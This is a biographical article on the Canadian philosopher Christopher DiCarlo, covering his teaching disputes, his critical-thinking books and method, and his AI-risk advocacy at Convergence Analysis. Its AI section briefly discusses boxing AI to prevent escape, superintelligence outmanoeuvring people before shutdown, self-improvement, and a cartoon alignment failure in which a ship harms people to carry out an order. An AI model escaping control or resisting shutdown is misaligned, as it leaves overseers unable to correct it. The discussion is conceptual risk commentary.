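# Christopher DiCarlo: Canadian philosopher, critical-thinking educator and AI ethicist

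## Education, university teaching and the "We are all African" dispute

Christopher DiCarlo (often printed "diCarlo") is a Canadian philosopher, educator and author who taught for years on contract at Ontario universities. His Big Think contributor page describes him as Senior Researcher and Ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a think tank that works on AI risks and governance, and lists *Building a God* among his books. In Canada he is also known as a humanist, someone with a non-religious outlook who bases ethics on human welfare, reason and evidence.

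### Degrees, teaching posts and Harvard

DiCarlo holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Waterloo, according to *We Are All African*, Derek Kaill's 2005 profile in the Canadian magazine *Humanist Perspectives*. He also studied under the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse. In an interview with Troy Bridgeman that the magazine ran twenty years later, also titled *We are all African*, DiCarlo called Ruse "my supervisor" and said he was the first evolutionist he had really studied under. He did not say where or for which degree, but it was probably at the University of Guelph, where Ruse taught until 2000.

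DiCarlo has held many teaching posts, which the sources date only loosely. By 2005 he had won a teaching award at Guelph and had taught for at least six or seven years at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, which puts his start there in the late 1990s. *We are all African*, York University's notice of a guest lecture that evidently took place in January 2007, lists him as professor of philosophy at the University of Ontario Institute of Technology (UOIT) in Oshawa. UOIT gave him a teaching award in September 2008, according to *Christopher diCarlo*, a 2010 conference biography from Atheist Freethinkers. A Secular Policy Institute biography written after August 2011 lists him at the University of Toronto, Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University) and Sheridan College.

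His connection with Toronto has lasted the longest of these. VoiceAmerica's *Christopher DiCarlo PhD* lists him in Human Biology and Philosophy there. According to the most recent biography, AbeBooks' *Christopher DiCarlo*, he "often teaches" in the Department of Biology at the Mississauga campus and at the Life Institute at Toronto Metropolitan. Most of this comes from short biographies that hosts and booksellers print, which speakers and authors usually supply themselves.

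The same caution applies to DiCarlo's time at Harvard, where he was a Visiting Research Scholar in the Department of Anthropology and the Peabody Museum of Archaeology and Ethnology. He dates his research there to the early 2000s. *Christopher Dicarlo*, an author page on the bookseller Alibris' site, lists him specifically in the Stone Age Laboratory. At Harvard he worked on two books, one on the evolution of human reasoning and one on the evolution of religion. Atheist Freethinkers reported in 2010 that he was still writing both. DiCarlo credits the visit with persuading him that the evidence for a common African origin was overwhelming.

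Much of DiCarlo's work in Ontario was sessional teaching, which universities pay by the course and which carries no permanent post. He told Bridgeman that it was like freelancing and meant teaching at three universities at once. He wanted a tenure-track post, a full-time academic job that can lead to a permanent appointment. A university can get rid of a sessional teacher without a dismissal by saying it has no courses to offer next term, which DiCarlo calls being "nudged". Sessional teachers with a union contract can build up seniority. DiCarlo had enough at Laurier that, by his account, the collective agreement required the university to shortlist and interview him when a full-time job in his subject came up.

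### The Laurier dispute

In 2005 DiCarlo was teaching critical thinking to a class of 93 at Laurier when he wrote "We are all African" on the board. He meant that every living person descends from people who lived in Africa, which is mainstream science. He based the statement on fossils, patterns of migration and tool use, and the Genographic Project, for which Spencer Wells and National Geographic were collecting DNA from people around the world to trace their ancestry. He also had a moral purpose. He reasoned that if everyone's ancestors came from the same place, then everyone is a kind of cousin and no race has a claim to higher status.

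An Indigenous student asked DiCarlo how he could know that. In the version Kaill wrote down at the time, the student said that carbon dating is flawed, that there was evidence of earlier people, and that their own people did not believe what he was teaching. DiCarlo granted part of this, but said of those who rejected the African origin, "I would maintain that they're wrong." He then proposed that they both bring their evidence to class and debate it. In the version DiCarlo gave Bridgeman, the student asked who was right and he answered, "Not your people". He suggested that the student invite elders while he invited scientists, and the class applauded. The debate did not take place, and Kaill writes that the student never came back to the classroom.

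Instead the student and two classmates complained to the university. Kaill reports that they found DiCarlo's position on evolution "religiously insensitive" and also raised concerns about fair grading and "talking about sex in class". The worry about grades is understandable, since DiCarlo had just told a student that their people were wrong and would also be marking that student's work. The complaint about sex baffled DiCarlo until he talked it over with a colleague and concluded that it must refer to homosexuality. He had told the class that homosexuality has a large biological component, and so is not a choice or a reason for moral blame.

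Twenty years later he described the complaints differently. He told Bridgeman that the students had accused him of racism, for foisting his own idea of equality on them, and of Eurocentrism, for using science to prove his point. This may not be a later embellishment, since Kaill heard him tell a humanist conference in Ottawa in June 2005 that some people took the message that way. Kaill and Bridgeman also differ on how he learned of the complaints, though both accounts may be true. Kaill describes a meeting at which the Associate Dean put them to him in a "vague manner", while Bridgeman describes a registered letter from the Associate Dean about ten days after the class.

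The larger disagreement concerns a tenure-track post in critical thinking that had come up at Laurier. DiCarlo says a vice-president had shown him the description. Kaill, writing while the matter was still open, called the post "currently-available" and reported that Laurier seemed set to pass DiCarlo over, although it had shortlisted him for such a post before. DiCarlo later told Bridgeman that no one got the job because the university withdrew it.

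The two accounts may describe different moments, since Laurier could have withdrawn the post after Kaill published. The difference still matters for judging motive, because passing over the senior teacher of a subject is a judgement about that teacher, whereas a university can cancel a post for budget or planning reasons unrelated to any candidate. DiCarlo says the union argued that Laurier had to shortlist and interview him, an argument that fits more easily with a search that was going ahead without him.

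Laurier's administration denied that the three students' letters had affected its decision. Kaill reports the denial in half a sentence and gives no other reason for the decision. DiCarlo did not mention the denial to Bridgeman.

The union filed a grievance under the collective agreement. According to DiCarlo, it requested emails from the dean, the associate dean and others, which showed that the agreement required the university to shortlist and interview him. The university then settled for what he calls a nominal amount. A nondisclosure agreement prevents him from giving the figure, and he says he would have preferred the job. He did not dispute Bridgeman's suggestion that nobody had admitted to being wrong. By his account, the union succeeded on a point of hiring procedure. He does not say that the emails linked the decision to the complaints, and a settlement without an admission does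 not establish whether they were linked.

Both accounts come from supporters of DiCarlo. Kaill was president of the Humanist Association of London and Area and ended his article by writing that DiCarlo deserved the support of all humanists. Bridgeman is a journalist, but he took DiCarlo's side throughout the conversation. Neither cites a press report or union document, gives the students' own version, or quotes a Laurier official, so the two articles present the case almost entirely as DiCarlo remembers it.

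DiCarlo now sees the dispute as an early case of cancel culture, in which universities treat students as clients and do not want to upset them. He also says that other universities heard about the settlement and blacklisted him. The blacklisting cannot have been complete, since UOIT was employing him by early 2007 and Toronto, Ryerson and Sheridan all hired him later. But none of the biographies lists a tenured or tenure-track post. Asked whether he had regrets, DiCarlo joked that his next T-shirt would read "get the tenure first" and said he did not know if he would do it again.

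### The phrase outside the classroom

DiCarlo first had "We are all African" printed on a T-shirt in 2005 and wore it that summer in Texas, where the Human Behavior and Evolution Society was meeting in Austin. A police officer at the Alamo looked him up and down. An African-American woman thanked him for wearing it and asked where she could buy one. DiCarlo told Kaill he meant the shirt as "an avenue for dialogue", and told Bridgeman that philosophers have a duty to continue the conversation outside the lecture hall.

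DiCarlo continued to promote the idea that "we are all African" for years. The spring 2006 issue of *Humanist Perspectives*, *Africa, the Cradle of Humanity*, included his article "We Are All African: Four Words that Can Change the World", on the DNA evidence and why it ought to end racism. His 2007 York lecture was titled "We Are All African: Our Greatest Discovery". In 2010 he wrote a cover article for *Free Inquiry*, the magazine of the American Council for Secular Humanism, and toured Canada and the United States with it. The University of Alabama announced in *UA ALLELE Lecture Series Looks at Human Origins in Africa* that he would give the fourth talk in its 2010–2011 series on evolution, in February 2011. Several of the university's science departments and its philosophy department supported the series. The title of his talk now included the question "Can Scientific Proof of Our Commonality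 Save Us?"

*Facts Don't Save*, an article in the religious magazine First Things, considered DiCarlo well-meaning and the problem he had noticed real, but thought his remedy hopeless. It argued that a bigot compares himself with the people around him now, by their colour, language, class or creed, and has no reason to care about a distant shared ancestor. It added that the belief that God made all people in his own image is also a belief in common ancestry, and a far more demanding one, yet over millennia it had not stopped people from treating each other horribly. The article noted that DiCarlo himself conceded, near the end of the *Free Inquiry* article, that his hope might be "just wishful thinking."

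The objection is a good one, and DiCarlo's later explanation of prejudice does not really answer it. He told Bridgeman that all mammals are born wary of strangers and become less wary once they learn that the stranger is no threat, whereas racism has to be added by indoctrination. His example was the chipmunks in his backyard, which would take peanuts from a visitor's hand by the end of an afternoon. But the chipmunks lose their fear because someone sits still and feeds them. If people also lose their fear of outsiders through contact, then a lecture on genetics helps mainly by taking an excuse away from those who claim that race marks a deep natural division. That makes "We are all African" useful, but less so than DiCarlo hoped.

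The campaign also raised money. DiCarlo commissioned a local artist to design a range of shirts, which he sold at lectures and on book tours, along with posters and bracelets from Anne-Marie Zajdlik's Bracelet of Hope campaign. Zajdlik was an HIV doctor in Guelph, and the proceeds DiCarlo passed on went to the Tsepong AIDS clinic in Lesotho. He did not tell Bridgeman how much the shirts brought in. Zajdlik told GuelphToday that she had inspired the city to help raise $1 million for the clinic, and the money kept it running through 2009, while it treated more than 11,000 people.

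DiCarlo says that in October 2010 he learned that the Richard Dawkins Foundation was releasing a "We are all Africans" shirt without acknowledging what he had lost because of the phrase. He says the foundation's executive director told him by phone that he did not own the phrase and should get a lawyer if he had an issue.

### The claim before the Human Rights Tribunal

DiCarlo also told Bridgeman that another southern Ontario university had fired him by 2010 for being an atheist. He said the case went to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario as a claim of discrimination based on creed, and that it was the first of its kind "as far as we know". He did not say how it ended.

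On 1 October 2010, DiCarlo gave a conference talk called "The Veneer of Tolerance". According to the synopsis in his Atheist Freethinkers biography, he argued that the most widespread intolerance of unbelievers is covert, and comes from neighbours, bosses and relatives who seem accepting but behave otherwise behind closed doors. Such prejudice would be difficult to prove before a tribunal, since by his description its target may never find out about it.

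The law was unsettled too. Ontario's Human Rights Code forbids discrimination because of creed in areas including employment and services, but does not define the word. The Ontario Human Rights Commission explains in *Defining creed* that its 1996 policy had equated creed with religion. The policy covered religions without a god but excluded "secular, moral or ethical beliefs", which made it an obstacle for an atheist who complained in 2010. But the Supreme Court of Canada had held since 1985 that the freedom of religion and conscience guaranteed by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which binds governments, protects people who do not believe.

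The tribunal answered the question on 13 August 2013, in a case about a Niagara school board. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission (2013), which intervened in the case, the board had at first let only the Gideons, who distribute Bibles, offer religious literature to grade five students whose parents consented. An atheist father asked to offer a children's book called *Just Pretend* on the same terms. The board refused, partly on the ground that atheism is not a religion.

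The father and his child won. Carter, Carter and Leddy (2013), in *Ontario Human Rights Tribunal Rules That Atheism Is Protected as a ‘Creed’*, a bulletin for religious charities, stress how carefully the tribunal reasoned. The tribunal held that the ban on discrimination because of creed protects people from unequal treatment over their beliefs about religion, and that rejecting all religion is such a belief. It did not declare atheism a religion. It gave the example of an employer who dismisses everyone who does not share the company president's faith. If creed meant only religion, dismissed employees of other faiths would have a claim, but dismissed atheists would not.

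That example is close to the wrong DiCarlo says he suffered, and the timing is consistent with part of his claim to be first. He may well have brought his complaint before the tribunal decided the Niagara case, and a complaint that the parties settle or drop produces no ruling on the law. But the ruling that the Commission cites for atheism is from the Niagara case, three years after DiCarlo lost his job. DiCarlo also offered Bridgeman nothing to support being first "in history", which is a much larger claim than being first in Ontario.

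## Humanist work, critical-thinking books and Critical Thinking Solutions

Organised humanism consists mostly of membership associations, local groups and small magazines that promote non-religious ethics and oppose religious privilege in schools and government. Michael Ruse brought DiCarlo into it by introducing him to some of the groups. DiCarlo told Bridgeman that people in the secular, humanist and atheist societies "came through big time" after the Laurier dispute. He also became close to Henry Morgentaler, the doctor whose court victory ended Canada's criminal abortion law. But DiCarlo said that if he had known how much the connection would damage his career, he might have waited until he had tenure to admit he was an atheist.

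### Humanist offices and awards

The Humanist Association of Canada, now Humanist Canada, named DiCarlo its Canadian Humanist of the Year in 2008, according to the introduction to a July 2012 interview on *Point of Inquiry*. The podcast is produced by the Center for Inquiry, an American think tank that promotes science and secular values. *Critical Thinking in a Post-Truth World of Alternative Facts* (2018), the University of Toronto Scarborough's notice of a talk he gave there, lists a second 2008 award, the Big Ideas award for Best Lecturer in Ontario from TV Ontario, the province's public educational broadcaster. Both dates come from hosts' introductions, not from announcements by the organizations that gave the awards.

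His positions with humanist and freethought groups are harder to date. In spring 2015 he was an advisory fellow of the Centre for Inquiry Canada, a fellow of the Society of Ontario Freethinkers and an adviser to Freethought TV. By 2020 he was a lifetime member of Humanist Canada and an "Expert Advisor" to the Centre for Inquiry Canada, according to the author note for his book of that year, as carried by the New Zealand bookseller The Nile. Such titles are usually honorary, but the groups also gave him audiences. In August 2011, local Center for Inquiry volunteers organised an evening for his first trade book at a Saskatoon library and hoped for 60 to 80 people, according to the student newspaper The Sheaf.

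DiCarlo also chairs ethics for the Canadian Mental Health Association. His author page at Humanist Perspectives adds the letters "WW", which presumably stand for Waterloo Wellington, the branch that covers Guelph. The introduction to a 2024 interview with the writer Scott Douglas Jacobsen for the Good Men Project omits them, which makes the post look national.

### The critical-thinking books

DiCarlo's best-known book before he turned to AI is *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, which Prometheus Books published in summer 2011. A 2005 article had already credited him with that title, and when Jacobsen read out a list of his books, it included a "CPS" guide to critical thinking with a very similar title, *How to Become a Good Pain in the Ass*. DiCarlo called this "a one-time publication by McGraw-Hill for a course". *Not Fake News* (2017), a press sheet that his publicist, PR by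 the Book, issued for a later book, dates it to 2007. So an earlier version almost certainly existed as a text for his own students. The two-year gap between the article and that date remains unexplained, though he may have been using or announcing the title before McGraw-Hill Ryerson printed it.

The 2011 book is 398 pages long and written for general readers who are new to the subject. In the first part, DiCarlo teaches the tools of argument. In the second, he introduces famous doubters, chiefly Socrates and the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. In the third, he discusses what he calls the "Big Five" questions, which ask what a person can know, why we exist, what we are, how we ought to act and what will become of us. He compares natural and supernatural answers to these questions and argues for the natural ones.

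Reviewers liked the first part best. The New York Journal of Books reviewer called it a very clear account of arguments and how to spot their flaws. The same reviewer found the last part unsurprising and complained that DiCarlo raised the possibility of holding religious and scientific views together but gave it "short shrift". The reviewer was more critical of the "Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge", or OSTOK, DiCarlo's account of how natural and cultural systems produce complex outcomes from chance and too many variables to name. The reviewer considered it an interesting worldview, but not a theory, nor even a rigorous argument by the standards the book set at the start. DiCarlo had used the same acronym for a computer he tried to get funded in the 1990s.

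Paul Taylor, a professional musician who reviewed the book for the British magazine *The Skeptic*, picked it up because of two diagrams that appeared to place critical thinking among natural and cultural systems. He found that they connected very little. One put sciences such as cytology on the same level as objects such as the solar system, and the other linked its items only to its title. He also thought that older guides, especially Diane Halpern's *Thought and Knowledge*, covered more topics in more detail. Seniye Groff, in the *Portland Book Review*, found the book too detailed and historical for readers who just wanted a process to apply, though she liked a worksheet on which readers list their biases. The library journal *CHOICE* recommended the book and said it could become the foundation for a course, according to an extract on the bookseller Fishpond's site.

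A biography from the Secular Policy Institute called the book a best-seller in the United States, but cited no sales figures or best-seller list. Prometheus published a second edition ten years later, which Massive Bookshop dates to 15 November 2021. Union Ave Books describes it as an anniversary edition with a new introduction. The philosophy index PhilArchive lists it as a reprint, so the text may have changed little.

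*Six Steps to Better Thinking: How to Disagree and Get Along* (2017) is much shorter, at 126 pages, and has a different purpose. DiCarlo wrote it after the 2016 American presidential election to help readers disagree completely with a neighbour or in-law without hating them. He did not want them to treat every opinion as equal. He told his publicist that feelings deserve validation only up to the point where they conflict with the facts. He published the book through FriesenPress, which authors pay to publish their work. The David Pakman Show interviewed him about it, but the praise on the press sheet consists entirely of endorsements. Two of the three endorsers, Ruse and the philosopher Jan Narveson, had ties to DiCarlo's education. Narveson was an emeritus professor at Waterloo, where DiCarlo took his doctorate. The third endorser was the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker.

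In June 2020, the American publisher Rowman & Littlefield released *So You Think You Can Think*. The 240-page book has almost the same subtitle as *Six Steps* and appears to be an expansion of it. The publisher's description, which the Italian bookseller laFeltrinelli reproduces, says the book offers six tools that make people "mature, diplomatic, and fair", but that the skills take time to learn. The 2017 press sheet uses nearly the same words. Publishers Weekly (2020) called the new book useful and thorough. Its reviewer mentioned arguments about Bigfoot and the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century physician whose challenge to customary medical practice led towards antiseptic procedures.

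Jacobsen's list also included *Teach Philosophy With a Sense of Humor*. DiCarlo commented only on the McGraw-Hill text and did not say whether this book was his. It does not appear among his books in the 2017 press sheet or the 2020 author note, and there is no good reason to credit him with it.

### How the method works

All of these books teach versions of a method DiCarlo calls the ABCs of critical thinking. He set it out most fully in *Introducing Standardized Critical Thinking Skills to Ontario High School Students*, an article in the spring 2015 issue of *Humanist Perspectives*. The article lists six parts, from A to F: argument, bias, context, diagramming, evidence and fallacies. In more recent work he often shortens the list to the first three.

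An argument, in this sense, is a conclusion and at least one premise, or reason to believe it. DiCarlo compares it to a house in which the conclusion is the roof, the premises are the walls that hold it up, and the assumptions are the foundation. He has students underline the conclusion of a written argument, circle words such as "because" and "therefore", number the premises and then draw the house. The drawing helps mainly by making them look for the assumptions, which people seldom state.

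DiCarlo divides biases into biological ones, such as those from age, health and emotion, and cultural ones, from family, religion, friends and the media. Context means the time, place and circumstances in which someone makes a claim. A critic who ignores it can easily end up attacking a position that nobody holds, which is the straw man fallacy. He planned to teach high-school students eight of the more than 150 fallacies that he says logicians have named.

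DiCarlo uses the everyday example of a toaster to explain scientific evidence. Someone puts in two slices of bread and finds them still untoasted a few minutes later. The other steps fit this example too. If the person says, "The toaster is broken, because it didn't toast the bread," the broken toaster is the conclusion, the untoasted bread is the premise, and the hidden assumption is that the toaster had power. A person who never liked that toaster may be too quick to blame it, which is bias. The context might be a storm that has put out lights along the street. To gather evidence, DiCarlo would check that the toaster is plugged in and then try another appliance in the same outlet. If that appliance works, the fault is in the toaster. Concluding that a teenage son must have broken it because he used it last would be the *post hoc* fallacy, which treats whatever came before an event as its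 cause.

Most of this is standard material from introductory logic courses, and DiCarlo does not claim otherwise. He contributes an arrangement that is easy to remember, though its categories sometimes overlap. The *New York Journal of Books* said he could have dropped the chapter on bias, because most of the biases he listed belonged under evidence or fallacies. His own article partly supports this by listing confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what agrees with one's existing beliefs, among the eight fallacies. Still, one reason to keep the step separate is that DiCarlo thinks admitting one's own biases is the hardest part of becoming a critical thinker, and a student who meets bias only in a list of errors will probably look for it in other people.

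The method also assumes that both sides want to follow it. DiCarlo told GuelphToday in 2020 that audiences most often asked him how to have an intelligent conversation with someone unwilling to listen. He was talking about QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of elite child abusers, whose followers dismiss any contrary report as part of the plot. He advised against ridicule. Conspiracy theories make people feel important and in control, he said, so a critic has to show them gradually that they can get the same status from careful thinking. This advice addresses motives and pride more than premises, and it goes somewhat beyond the ABCs. He later developed a course on the problem, *How to Talk to a Conspiracy Theorist*, which the Life Institute in Toronto scheduled for autumn 2023, as he mentioned in *Empowering Yourself Against Misinformation, Disinformation, and Conspiracy Theories*.

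### Critical Thinking Solutions and the schools campaign

DiCarlo sells the same skills through Critical Thinking Solutions, an educational consulting business that he founded and runs for individuals, companies and non-profit organisations. The business dates from about 2014 or earlier, since a Secular Policy Institute biography from around then lists him as its director. One likely customer was the Country Day School, a private school north of Toronto. In *The ABC's of Critical Thinking in the Classroom*, the school reports that he gave the keynote at a June training session for its middle and senior teachers, some time after *Six Steps* came out, and refers readers to the company's website. The biographies name no other clients and give no prices or revenue, so it is unclear whether this is a substantial firm or one man's speaking and training work.

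His larger ambition was to get critical thinking into public schools. By his account, he spent about five years lobbying politicians, the Ontario Ministry of Education, principals and teachers. In the summer of 2014, the ministry and the trustees of the Upper Grand District School Board, which runs the public schools in and around Guelph, agreed to a pilot. He argued first that if only some students learn to reason well, they have an unfair advantage over the rest. He also complained that Ontario taught the subject "à la carte", so that what students learned depended on what their teachers chose, and that the results showed in first- and second-year university students.

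The Ontario Public School Boards' Association documented the pilot in *Upper Grand DSB Critical Thinking Initiative*, though it mistook DiCarlo for a psychology professor. The week-long programme began in September 2014 and ran at Centre Dufferin District High School in Shelburne and at Guelph Collegiate and Centennial Collegiate in Guelph. Citing the *Guelph Mercury*, the association added that the board might expand the programme and develop it as a model for teachers.

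How far the programme spread afterwards is much less clear. The 2018 Scarborough notice says that other Ontario school boards adopted it, but does not name them. DiCarlo also turned the material into the Critical Thinking Project, an international programme for students and teachers. According to PR by the Book, schools in Guatemala, Rwanda, Uganda and Ghana had adopted it by 2017. VoiceAmerica lists the same four countries and adds "further interest" from China, Colombia, Brazil, Afghanistan and Iran. The Country Day School, which says it took its information from DiCarlo's website, gives the same list with Cuba in place of Brazil. All three accounts are probably copies of one biography, so their agreement adds little evidence. None names a school abroad or a local partner, or gives a number of students, so "adopted" could mean anything from a national course to one teacher using a set of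 handouts.

In 2024, DiCarlo described his results more modestly than the biographies do. He told Jacobsen that getting critical thinking into schools had been "the toughest thing of my career". He reported "some success" under Ontario's Liberal government, which had let him start pilot projects and had generated some interest, but he did not mention the other boards or the four countries. He was still lobbying to add critical thinking to the high-school curriculum, either as a two-week unit that would fit into any course or as its own course, and after that to elementary schools. In 2017, he had gone to Ireland at the invitation of its president, Michael Higgins, to discuss teaching critical thinking to children.

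His evidence for the benefits of critical-thinking education is weak by the standards he teaches. His 2015 article cites correlations between literacy and national income, and between low literacy and imprisonment. He suggested to Jacobsen that the most successful countries are rich and happy partly because their schools teach critical thinking. But literacy is different from training in argument, and rich countries can afford better schools, so their wealth may be a cause of good schooling rather than a result of it.

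A test of the students would be more persuasive, such as one that compared how well they judged arguments before and after the week, or compared them with a class that had not taken part. Neither DiCarlo's article nor the school boards' association reports one. DiCarlo has raised the same objection himself. When the chair of a university philosophy department told him that students did not need a separate course in critical thinking because they "pick it up" in their other classes, his response to the idea was, "how do you test for that?"

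## From a 1990s computer plan to Convergence Analysis

DiCarlo told Jacobsen in 2024 that he had meant to spend the rest of his life promoting critical thinking, until "everything nudged me back into doing AI". By his account, he had already tried to get a thinking machine built in the 1990s.

### The OSTOK Project and the draft accord

DiCarlo called this plan the OSTOK Project. He wanted an "inference machine", a computer that would draw conclusions from information better than people can. He reasoned that people build telescopes to see farther and microscopes to see smaller things, so they should also build "big brains" to think better. He hoped the machine would cure cancer, beat Alzheimer's disease and work out what to do about climate change, but he never found financial or political backing. He told Jacobsen what the machine was for but not how it would work, so it is hard to tell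 whether OSTOK was a technical design or only a proposal that somebody should produce one.

He says he also drafted an accord for the United Nations or some independent organisation to develop. Everyone building this kind of computer would have to register, so that others knew who was doing what and where. The accord called for transparency and accountability, and for a body with the power to punish a company or country that went "too far too fast" and to shut down its project. DiCarlo also intended to "box" his own machine so that outsiders could not hack into it and it could not escape.

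Enforcement is the difficult part of such an accord, since a country that wants to get ahead can choose not to register. In 2024, DiCarlo raised the possibility of governments tracking advanced computer chips the way they track uranium and plutonium to know who might be building nuclear weapons. He was not sure it would work, and thought there might be ways around it.

The only evidence for the project and the accord is DiCarlo's recollection some thirty years later. No proposal, funding application or draft from the 1990s appears to be public. He used the acronym in his 2011 book, well before ChatGPT, but there it stood for a theory of knowledge, not a computer. The worry behind the accord is older than the 1990s. The slides for DiCarlo's lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* open with the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 remark that an ultraintelligent machine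 would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. It is therefore plausible that a philosopher was thinking about this in the 1990s, but without the text nobody can tell how much of the accord DiCarlo had worked out then and how much he has added in hindsight.

### Why DiCarlo returned to AI

DiCarlo says he returned because ChatGPT changed his estimate of when very powerful AI would arrive. He had thought it was at least 40 years away, but came to believe it was "more like four".

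DiCarlo was already discussing the future of AI in public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That August, the Centre for Inquiry Canada had posted a podcast episode with him on the subject, which Payne (2022) introduced in *Will Artificial Intelligence bolster or destroy humanity?* DiCarlo told Jacobsen that "ChatGPT-3" had changed his mind, so he may have been thinking partly of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. ChatGPT probably made his existing interest in AI urgent.

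DiCarlo expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. He contrasts it with narrow AI, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which only does the job it was built for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, an article for Humanist Perspectives, he writes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would be to us as we are to ants. He does not always distinguish between the two. He told Jacobsen that AGI would be "superior to humans in every way", which describes superintelligence.

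The distinction would matter less if one soon led to the other, as DiCarlo fears. An AI that can improve its own design could produce a better designer, which could improve the design again. He calls this "technoselection". A machine could choose the traits of its successor, whereas a giraffe cannot decide that its offspring will have longer necks. Such changes would therefore have a direction, which natural selection lacks. They would not necessarily be as immediate as DiCarlo says, since a new system still needs chips, electricity and time to train.

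Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions. DiCarlo illustrates the problem with an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which Rick tells his spaceship to keep a girl named Summer safe. When a man bangs on the ship, it kills him. Summer objects, so the ship paralyses the next man instead, again following the order in a way she would not accept.

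If alignment fails, DiCarlo wants people to be able to control the system, and if control fails, to contain it. But he also says that a superintelligence would have outmanoeuvred people by the time they thought of switching it off. If he is right, control and containment help mainly with weaker systems, and safety from a superintelligence depends almost entirely on alignment. He also suggests building separate "AGI angels", each limited to one job, such as planning a trip to California, instead of an all-purpose "AGI god". Such a planner would be narrow AI by the usual definition, however clever it was. DiCarlo concedes that somebody would eventually want to unite the angels.

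His largest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He thinks governments have focused more on bias, misinformation and lost jobs. He told Jacobsen that the forecast likelihood of "harm to humankind" was between 5% and 20%, and that even 5% would justify precautions. He did not name the forecasts or say how bad the harm would be, which is a serious gap because a 5% chance of extinction justifies far more precaution than a 5% chance of a long power cut.

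### Convergence Analysis and DiCarlo's job there

Convergence Analysis is a non-profit think tank that studies how AI might develop, recommends policies and tries to make the public aware of the risks. David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain started it in 2017 as a research collaboration on existential risk. They spent 2021 to 2023 building an institution, and Convergence Analysis announced its launch in March 2024 with a team of ten. Its staff work in Britain, the United States, Canada and Portugal, which may be why some of DiCarlo's biographies describe it as UK-based and others as international. DiCarlo was a senior researcher there by the launch, but the announcement does not give the date he joined.

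The organisation has three programmes. In AI Clarity, researchers set out different paths AI might take and ask which strategies would work across them. In AI Governance, they study and recommend policies. AI Awareness is for the general public and includes DiCarlo's book *Building a God* and his podcast. He described his job to Jacobsen as banging "this gong as loudly as possible", so that the public learns what is happening in AI and can elect politicians who understand it.

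His colleagues did the policy work for which Convergence claims the most influence. According to the organisation's *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, they advised the US Bureau of Industry and Security on a proposed reporting rule for powerful AI models, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adopted some of their wording. The review does not credit DiCarlo with any of this work, much of which came from a report on national registries of AI models that Convergence produced with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

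Convergence Analysis says the report came about after its researchers surveyed AI regulation in the United States, China and the EU and noticed that few people were studying registration. A model registry resembles the registration that DiCarlo says he proposed in the 1990s, but nothing suggests that the researchers got the idea from his accord.

Convergence had nine people in 2024 and a budget of $950,000, of which $768,000 went on salaries and related costs. Its money came from individual philanthropists and from grant-makers concerned about existential risk, chiefly the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute provided $357,000 of the roughly $800,000 that Convergence raised that year. This money was for work on the concentration of power and a conference on AI's economic effects, so it probably did not pay directly for DiCarlo's programme.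 Still, it is useful for an audience to know that DiCarlo was warning the public about AI on behalf of an organisation whose donors already shared the worry, though that does not make the warning wrong.

Audiences may not always have known about DiCarlo's connection to Convergence Analysis. When he appeared on the Boston public radio station WBUR in April 2025, *Ask the ethicist* (2025) introduced him as a philosopher who taught at the University of Toronto and had written a book on AI, but did not mention Convergence.

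### The podcast, courses and lectures

DiCarlo's podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, began in January 2024, and Convergence Analysis counted 23 episodes in its review. The guests included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer and the AI safety researchers Steve Omohundro and Robert Trager. Other guests had little to do with AI, including Mick West, who investigates conspiracy theories; Kelly Carlin, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin; and the evangelical leader Charles McVety. DiCarlo said he had "never liked somebody so much with whom I've disagreed more" than McVety. He told Jacobsen that the second season was entirely about AI, so the 23 episodes are probably not all AI education. He also hoped to recruit the actor Keanu Reeves as a spokesperson for AI safety.

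Convergence also reported two introductory courses on AI ethics with the Life Institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, which offers courses to older adults. In his standard lecture for other audiences, DiCarlo explains what AI is, goes through its benefits and possible harms, and ends with what the public can do about it. Robert Bernstein's *Building a God*, a local news report on DiCarlo's talk of the same name, describes him telling the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara that AI is like a tsunami on the horizon, which does not look like much from the shore but is 100 feet tall and coming at 100 miles an hour.

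These humanist societies were a natural place for him to start, since he had been speaking to such groups for two decades, but they are small. Convergence reached more people through TikTok, where its AI Awareness videos had more than 184,000 views. The opening of the review gives this figure as "over 184,000 viewers", which is a larger claim because one person can account for several views. A view can also last only a few seconds. The newsletter gained just over 200 subscriptions, or about one for every 900 TikTok views, and is probably a better guide to how many people wanted to hear more.

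None of these numbers measures whether anyone understood AI better afterwards. Convergence Analysis wrote that its awareness work had "confirmed" that the public was curious but poorly educated about AI, but it cited no survey and reported no test of the Life Institute students. Convergence also spent $40,000 on publicity for DiCarlo's book, half of its spending outside salaries, travel and its conference. This shows that it took the book seriously, but not whether the book improved public understanding.

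### After the 2024 review

In March 2025, Convergence Analysis expected to run out of money that June. It had raised $200,000 from individual donors since January, but needed another $440,000 to last until the end of the year and a further $440,000 for a six-month reserve. It was also planning a book tour for DiCarlo from May, with talks, interviews and town-hall discussions in the United States and Canada. The 2025 budget looks small for such a tour, with $25,000 for travel and $25,000 for all other costs besides salaries. The organization had spent $40,000 on book publicity alone the year before.

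Convergence does not appear to have said publicly whether it closed the gap, but at least one of its senior people left and another may have. Justin Bullock, who edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, was a senior researcher at the launch. By April 2025, *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) listed him under the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Deric Cheng, who led Convergence's governance work, now describes that as a former job. He is Director of Research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the economic benefits of AI. He also leads the AGI Social Contract, an economic policy project that Convergence had called its largest current initiative in March 2025. Losing both would hurt a team of nine, but people also leave well-funded organisations, so these moves do not show that Convergence shut down.

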